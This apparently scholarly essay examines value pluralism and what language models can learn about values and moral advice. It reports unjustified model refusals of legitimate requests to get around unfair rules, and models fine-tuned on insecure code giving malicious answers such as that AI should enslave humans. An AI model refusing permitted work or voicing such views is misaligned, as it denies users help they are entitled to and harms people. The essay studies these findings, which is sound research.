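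Dworkin's best example is liberty. Berlin understood it as freedom from interference, so that every law, even a justified one, restricts it to some extent. Dworkin asked whether the law against murder takes away anything that a would-be murderer should have had. If nothing of value is lost, then liberty, understood as something valuable, cannot be the freedom to do whatever one likes. It might instead be the freedom to do what one likes while respecting other people's rights. A fair tax would then not restrict liberty in any regrettable way, and one supposed conflict between liberty and equality would disappear.

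Dworkin treated honesty and kindness in the same way. He thought we should consider more carefully what kindness requires before deciding that it conflicts with honesty. If a colleague asks for comments on a bad manuscript, for example, we may seem to have to choose between cruelty and dishonesty, but it may not be kind to let someone publish a bad book. Dworkin also warned against confusing uncertainty with the absence of an answer. "Neither option is better" is a moral claim like any other, and someone who makes it needs an argument.

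Williams objected that Dworkin's account of liberty makes real losses hard to see. People who must obey a law they voted against may reasonably feel less free, even if the law is just, and it would be strange to tell them that they have lost nothing. Redefining values until they agree can also resemble adding epicycles to save a theory. Dworkin thought that an interpretation needs support from other convictions, and his argument about murder provides some. It is much less obvious that equally good arguments will resolve every conflict. The warning about uncertainty also applies to him, since the claim that these values fit together needs an argument too.

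John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium makes fewer assumptions about the result. People start from moral judgements they make carefully and with confidence, such as that slavery is wrong, and look for principles that would explain them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, either may have to change, and the adjustments continue until the two fit. Scientists also adjust theories and observations to each other, so defenders of the method see no reason to expect less from it in ethics.

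But the method does not guarantee a system without conflicts. Someone might reach equilibrium with seven principles and no rule for ranking them. Other people might start from different judgements and reach a different equilibrium. And as with C. I. Lewis's witnesses, agreement among the starting judgements is evidence of truth only if those judgements have some credibility of their own.

### Moral truth as coherence

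Michael Lynch's *Truth as One and Many* (2009) offers a different reason to expect moral truths to be systematic. He thinks that truth has a single role, roughly to make a belief correct, but different properties can fill this role in different domains. A belief about a mountain may be true because it corresponds to the mountain, while a moral belief may be true because it belongs to a coherent moral outlook and would still fit as that outlook improved, provided the factual beliefs behind it are also true.

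The pluralists infer from the lack of a hidden moral reality that moral truths need not fit together. If Lynch is right, this lack supports the opposite conclusion, because it leaves coherence as the only thing moral truth could consist in. Two judgements that could not belong to the same coherent outlook could then not both be true within a single outlook. Russell's objection that a false account can be coherent would also be somewhat weaker, because there would be no separate moral facts for a coherent outlook to get wrong.

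This definition makes moral truth systematic only to a limited degree. Two incompatible outlooks might both remain coherent through every improvement, and Lynch's account would give no way to decide which was right. A single outlook might also support neither answer to some questions. And a coherent outlook can include both honesty as a reason to tell the friend about his novel and kindness as a reason not to. A pluralist can accept that moral truths never contradict each other, as Lynch's view requires, and still hold that values conflict.

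### Verdicts without a formula

Pluralists can reject the idea of a moral system without claiming that moral truths contradict each other. They can make the weaker claim that general principles may not imply the right verdict in every case. Suppose every situation has exactly one correct verdict, which may be that a person should choose a particular option or that either option is acceptable. A complete list of these verdicts would contain no contradictions, but there might be no set of principles from which anyone could work it out.

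This claim is compatible with all four principles of deontic logic and with Brink's treatment of ties. It also fits what the pluralists wrote about choice. Nagel thought that people could make good decisions when values conflict, but that they needed practical judgement because no general theory would tell them how. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) reports that Williams considered ethical life too untidy for any systematic moral theory to capture.

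Utilitarians would still reject the weaker claim, because their principle and the facts together determine every verdict. Dworkin might accept that no formula exists but insist that a good interpretation of our values would still support each verdict. So the weaker claim is not proven, but most objections to moral dilemmas do not affect it.

If truths about values do not form a system, a model may have to learn a great many verdicts one at a time. Suppose that 20 considerations can bear on a decision, and that each can be absent, weak or strong. There are then 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combinations. A formula with one weight for each consideration would cover them all with 20 numbers. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy argues that no such formula can work, because a consideration can count in favour of one action and against another. For example, fun is usually a reason to do something, but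 a bully's enjoyment of tormenting someone does not count in favour of doing it.

Moral truths would still be more closely connected than strangers' birthdays. If one option is both more honest and kinder than another, and nothing else is at stake, it is better, and we can see this without measuring honesty and kindness on a common scale. Verdicts on similar cases also support one another. In McConnell's example, someone should miss lunch with a friend to help the victim of an accident. It would be odd to accept this and deny that they should miss lunch to help two victims. But the first verdict is very little help in deciding whether they should break a promise to a dying parent to help a stranger.

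## What models can learn about values, and who decides

Queloz draws two conclusions from the claim that truths about values do not form a system. These truths will be harder for language models to learn than geography, because models can infer fewer of them from the others. People will also be less able to leave their decisions to models.

### Learning verdicts without principles

People often make judgements that nobody can derive from principles, and a model can learn to predict them. English speakers mostly agree on which vessels are cups and which are bowls, without an agreed definition of either. A model can learn the difference from examples because similar vessels usually have the same name.

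Moral verdicts may be learnable in the same way. Suppose that people's verdicts on two very similar cases agree 95% of the time. A model that copies the verdict on the most similar case it has read will be right 95% of the time, without using any principle. If the most similar case is only loosely related and agreement falls to 60%, this method is not much better than tossing a coin.

To predict verdicts, then, a model needs the verdicts to be regular across cases, and it needs enough cases to learn from. Regularity is a weak form of coherence, since one verdict makes another more likely, but it does not require a set of principles that implies every verdict. If "asystematic" only means that no such principles exist, Queloz's inference does not hold in general. It does hold for cases unlike anything in the training text, where a principle would help most.

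A model that predicts moral verdicts well has only learned what people think. If its training text came entirely from a slave-owning society, it would learn that the writers approved of slavery. The same writers' condemnation of kidnapping might give it a clue that they were wrong. But if pluralists are right, two moral claims can conflict without either being false. In that case, the lack of a system would limit a model's ability to correct moral errors more than its ability to predict what people think.

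Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026), in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, blame the design of the models rather than the nature of values. They argue that nothing in a neural network's design requires it to recombine what it has learned in new ways, and that written reasoning and training on human ratings compensate for this flaw without fixing it, as epicycles did in Ptolemy's astronomy. But their evidence shows only that models fail to combine familiar pieces, such as two school mathematics problems in a row. A model could recombine ideas perfectly and still be unable to infer whether honesty outweighs kindness in a new case, because nothing else it knew determined the answer.

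### Showing conflicts instead of averaging them

In *Value Kaleidoscope* (2024), Taylor Sorensen and colleagues worry that models that fit averages to large amounts of data may "wash out" the conflicts between values that people want them to represent. Suppose that raters score a white lie from −2 (clearly wrong) to +2 (clearly right), and that half choose −2 and half +2. The average is 0, the same as for a choice nobody cares about, such as which sock to put on first.

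Pre-training does not have to erase disagreement about values, because the training penalty is lowest when a model matches the proportions in its text. The disagreement disappears when a system turns those proportions into a single answer. If 60% of writers would tell the truth in some situation and 40% would lie, a model that always gives its most probable answer will recommend telling the truth every time. Choosing the majority answer can remove scattered errors on factual questions, but in a conflict of values, the minority view it removes may not be an error.

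Queloz finds the same problem in a project that extracted moral and social requirements from a language model and then filtered them for consistency. If the true requirements conflict, such a filter makes the result less accurate.

Sorensen and colleagues tried to preserve the conflicts by writing them into the training data. They started with 1.3 million situations people had submitted to Delphi, an earlier system for moral judgements, and reduced them to about 31,000. They then had GPT-4 list values, rights and duties that bore on each situation, which produced 218,000 examples. Human annotators considered 91% of them high quality.

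The researchers used these examples to train a smaller model, Kaleido. Queloz describes how it handles a situation such as "Telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings":

1. Kaleido generates 100 considerations, such as honesty and the friend's well-being.
2. It drops those that have little relevance to the situation.
3. It removes near-duplicates by comparing their wording.
4. It gives each remaining consideration a relevance score between 0 and 1, and estimates whether it supports the action, opposes it or could do either.
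5. It writes a short explanation for each one, for instance that someone who values honesty may do better to tell the truth even if it hurts.

People who compared Kaleido's lists of considerations with GPT-4's found Kaleido's more accurate and broader, even though Kaleido was trained on GPT-4's output. One likely reason is that Kaleido generates many more considerations than it keeps.

Queloz thinks such lists can be valuable because they remind people of things they had not considered. But he argues that a model which displays conflicts is no better able than GPT-4 to make up for omissions and mistakes in its data. He is right about considerations that are missing altogether. If GPT-4's output had never included what people owe to future generations, nothing in Kaleido's data would have led it to add this. But Kaleido does go beyond its data in a more modest way, by applying familiar considerations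 to new situations, which requires only regularity.

### Tests of moral competence

If values were much harder to learn than facts, we would expect models to do badly on tests of moral reasoning. Most of these tests are not well suited to showing this. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, reviews 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the moral competence of language models.

| What the researchers examined | Number of papers (of 69) |
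|---|---|
| The model's verdict on a case | 68 |
| Whether the verdict matched a reference answer | 52 |
| The model's justification for its verdict | 33 |
| Whether verdicts were consistent across similar or repeated questions | 28 |
| Whether the model weighed the morally relevant features of a case | 23 |
| Whether the model could adopt a different moral outlook on request | 13 |
| Whether the verdict was reasonable, even if it differed from a reference answer | 10 |
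| Whether the model could tell that it needed more information | 3 |

Comparing a model's answers with a reference answer works poorly when reasonable people disagree. If raters split 60 to 40 on every case and the researchers use the majority view as the answer, a model that always sides with the majority will score 100%, even though it captures none of the disagreement. Only 30 of the papers explicitly used cases with conflicting values. By the reviewers' count, all but one also gave the model descriptions in which someone had already picked out the morally relevant facts.

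In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Lazar describes newer work that tries to avoid these problems. His group asks whether a model's response is well reasoned and falls within a socially acceptable range, without assuming that every dilemma has one right answer.

One of its studies re-examined MoReBench, a test that scores a model's analysis of each case against detailed criteria written by philosophers. The best models met only about 60–70% of the criteria, but nobody had measured how well people would do. Lazar and his colleague Menghang Zhu therefore asked models to write the criteria themselves. The models' criteria scored up to 89% when judged against the philosophers' criteria. They were also less ambiguous, and models' scores on the original test rose significantly when the researchers removed ambiguities from the philosophers' criteria.

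In another study, researchers asked models to pick out the morally relevant features of 1,000 written cases, then added irrelevant details, distractions or an unrelated chat transcript. The models still picked out mostly the same features. The test measures whether a model's choices are stable, not whether they are right. Lazar acknowledges that it may be too easy, although a model with 0.5 billion parameters failed it.

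Lazar concludes that moral reasoning about single written cases is "either solved or solvable". This is good evidence that models can learn a lot about values without a system of moral principles. But most of the cases involve familiar situations, where regularity helps most. He also notes that anyone who has reduced a real situation to fewer than 500 words has already picked out most of what matters. His group has begun testing models on video clips filmed from a person's point of view, which contain far more irrelevant detail, but it doesn't yet have human results for comparison.

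### Whether a model's values fit together

A model can handle each case sensibly and still have values that do not fit together. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested this by giving language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and making them say which they preferred. They then looked for a scale of value that would explain the choices. Each outcome A has an average value μ_A and a variance σ_A², which allows for the model choosing differently on different occasions. The probability that the model prefers A to B is

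P(A over B) = Φ[(μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)]

The function Φ converts any number into a probability, giving 50% for 0, 84% for 1 and 98% for 2. Suppose A, B and C have average values of 2, 1 and 0, and each has a variance of one half. The model should then prefer A to B 84% of the time and B to C 84% of the time, and from this we can predict that it will prefer A to C 98% of the time.

The choices of larger and more capable models fitted such a scale better. These models were also less likely to have circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in models as they get larger.

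Lazar and his colleagues Elena Ajayi and Angelica Chowdhury tested this claim with a more demanding method. They took outcomes from the same list and turned each into a "ladder" of seven versions that differed only in how much good they contained. One ladder might run from saving one hectare of rainforest to saving a million. When asked directly, the models put the versions in the expected order about 97% of the time.

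The researchers then had the models compare every version with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. If a model picks saving ten hectares over restoring a cathedral in 70% of comparisons, it should pick saving a hundred hectares at least as often. The best models scored between 70% and 80% on a measure of how well they followed this order, and GLM 4.5 Base, a base model, scored 10%. Some of the shortfall may be due to chance, because an option with a 50% chance of being picked each time will win at most 8 or at least 12 of 20 comparisons about half the time. Still, the models were evidently much better at ranking the versions directly than at keeping to that ranking when they compared the versions with other outcomes.

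Lazar reports that models were more coherent on subjects close to those covered in their post-training. He suspects that post-training gives a model a stable character only on these subjects, and that on others the model reverts to the mix of outlooks in its pretraining text. His group has not yet tested this.

A person forced to choose between becoming a banker and becoming an artist will name one, even if the two are on a par. A scale fitted to such answers therefore can't show that the person, or the model, had a common measure for the two careers.

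Changing one of a model's values can also change others, which is further evidence that they are linked. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. The fine-tuned model gave malicious or otherwise harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, sometimes writing that AI should enslave humans. The original model never gave such answers to these questions. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause it.

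By contrast, when Tian and Rizoiu taught models a false capital, the models' answers to other kinds of question barely changed. A change in conduct can evidently spread much further than a change in a single fact. But the change in conduct did not produce a consistently malicious character. The fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1 that Graham and colleagues studied had also learned to write insecure code, and it contradicted itself about what it was.

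None of this shows that values themselves form a system. In the United States, someone's view on gun control helps predict their view on taxes, but neither view is much of a reason for the other. A model trained on what Americans write would learn the correlation anyway. Likewise, malicious code and contempt for humans may go together in a model because the same sorts of people, or fictional characters, produce both. This would explain why changing one changes the other, whether or not they are logically related.

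A set of preferences can be consistent and still be bad. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's choices implied that lives in some countries were worth more than lives in others, and such a ranking can be fully consistent. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) therefore separates two questions: whether a model applies one ethical framework consistently, and which framework it should adopt.

Contradictions in a model's preferences also do not support pluralism, just as a pupil's contradictory answers do not show that arithmetic is inconsistent.

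### Two senses of "What should I do?"

Queloz thinks people should hesitate to leave their decisions to a model even if it became an excellent judge of values. He first distinguishes deciding what to believe from deciding what to do. Anyone who asks whether Keats died in Rome should accept the same answer, but the question of whether to become a philosopher or a consultant may have no answer that holds for everyone.

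He then distinguishes two senses of the question "What should I do?", developing an idea of Bernard Williams's. In the impersonal sense, the question is which action the relevant considerations favour, and a friend or a model can answer it. In the first-person sense, the question remains for the person who has to act.

Suppose Nadia knows that she has every reason to visit her aunt in hospital this evening, but would much rather go to a concert. When she asks herself what she should do, she already knows the reasons and is asking whether to act on them. A model can generate the answer that she should go to the hospital, but her own deliberation will lead her to go only if she reaches that conclusion herself.

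One might reply that Nadia could adopt a rule of always following the model's advice. Queloz answers that she would still have to decide when and how to act on it. This answer is weak, because she could ask the model about those details too. A driver who follows a satellite navigation system still turns the wheel and could ignore the directions at any junction, but has left the choice of route to the system. The argument shows that nobody else can make up Nadia's mind for her, but not that she should do the reasoning herself.

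People may be willing to hand over that reasoning. Queloz cites a 2025 study in which people considered advice from GPT-4o more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* column. According to *Limitations of Computational Morality*, other studies have found that an AI adviser can subtly influence people's moral judgements.

Queloz's argument is stronger about what is important to a particular person. Kaleido's relevance scores don't measure this, since they mostly reflect how likely GPT-4 was to mention a consideration in a given situation. A better model might predict what people in general find relevant, or even what Nadia usually does. But she might still have to decide how important the visit is to her tonight compared with the concert.

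### How much the argument owes to pluralism

Queloz grants that the first-person question would remain even if all truths about values fitted together perfectly. A utilitarian who has calculated that she should give away half her income still has to decide whether to do it. The distinction between the two senses therefore doesn't depend on pluralism. Queloz claims only that pluralism gives the agent more to do ("the less systematicity, the more human agency"), because people have to judge what is most important whenever values conflict and no rule decides between them.

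Whether this follows depends on how values fail to form a system. If every situation has one correct verdict but no set of principles implies all the verdicts, a model might still learn many of them from similar cases and pass them on. Nadia would then have no larger part in the decision than if utilitarianism were true, because either way there would be a right answer for her to accept or ignore.

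The person choosing has a larger part in the decision only if the considerations leave the answer open. If two careers are on a par, she may choose either, and even a model that captured every relevant truth could not narrow the choice further. Queloz thinks she should not just toss a coin, since she can ask herself which considerations matter more to her. His argument therefore depends on there being hard choices of this kind. Truths about values need not contradict one another for it to work, and showing that nobody can derive them from principles would not be enough to support it.

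Ruth Chang and Queloz describe such choices differently. Chang thinks a person who commits to one option creates a reason for choosing it. Queloz says the person discovers something about themselves, and that nobody else can make this discovery for them. The second claim is doubtful, because friends sometimes realise before we do that we will never be happy in an office. Chang's account supports Queloz's conclusion better than his own does. If Nadia's commitment creates the reason, a model cannot find that reason beforehand, although it might correctly predict what she will choose.

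The argument also applies mainly to decisions about a person's own life. Queloz writes that what matters is sometimes that a decision "should be ours", even if it isn't the best one. This is a good reason for Nadia to choose her own career. But if a doctor has one bed for two patients, neither would accept that the doctor's choice was right because it was true to who the doctor is. There may be other good reasons to keep a human in charge of such decisions, such as giving the patients someone to hold responsible, but those would apply even if values formed a perfect system.

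### Personalised and generalist advisers

If good advice depends on what is important to the person asking, a natural response is to tailor the adviser to that person. In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) propose training language models on a person's writing and other information about them. Such a model could make the person's values explicit. They would use both past and present data because people's moral outlooks change.

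In *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors*, a commentary on Queloz's paper, Leuenberger (2025) argues instead that the personal nature of deliberation counts against personalised advisers and in favour of generalist ones, which are not tailored to anyone.

This makes sense if people partly shape themselves by what they decide. Suppose a man has put his career before his friends for twenty years and is wondering whether to stop. An adviser trained on his emails and past choices would probably conclude that his career matters more to him, just when he is reconsidering that priority. A generalist adviser would set out the reasons on both sides without presenting either as who he really is. Up-to-date information would help the personalised adviser only if the man had already begun to express his doubts.

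Relying on an adviser may also make people worse at choosing. In Live Science's *AI can stunt the skills necessary for independent self creation*, Leuenberger warns that someone who lets an algorithm tell them which political candidate they like may eventually forget how to work it out themselves. The warning also applies to generalist advisers if people simply follow their recommendations.

In *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors*, Queloz (2025) takes up Leuenberger's argument against personalisation, but holds that the lack of a system among values limits generalist advisers as well.

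If a generalist adviser recommends one option where values conflict and have no common ranking, it has in effect adopted a ranking, and it may apply the same one to millions of people who would have chosen differently. If it only lists the considerations, as Kaleido does, it leaves the hardest part, weighing them, to the user. The list can still be very useful, especially to someone who has overlooked a consideration. Where one option is better, a generalist adviser can recommend it, so this limitation affects only some of the questions people ask.

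Defenders of personalised advisers have suggested "co-reasoning", in which the adviser works through a decision with the user. In *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), Queloz objects that this overlooks differences in power among those involved. He warns that personalised advice can turn an injustice into a private problem. For instance, an adviser might help an underpaid nurse become more resilient when the real problem is low pay.

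He proposes three constraints. Preventing some people from dominating others should take priority, the public should be able to contest the norms an adviser follows, and an adviser should not be allowed to tailor some civic burdens, perhaps including jury service, to the individual.

The demand that the public be able to contest these norms already applies to ordinary chatbots. In another study Lazar describes, his group asked models to help users get around rules. Some of the rules were unjust, illegitimate or absurd, while in other cases the models had good reason to refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in all conditions, and Grok agreed to help with many requests of either kind. Claude and Gemini distinguished between them better, though they too refused some requests they should have granted. Lazar thinks the unjustified refusals come from post-training, not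 from a lack of ability. If he is right, the answer a user gets about whether to obey an unfair rule depends partly on which company trained the model.
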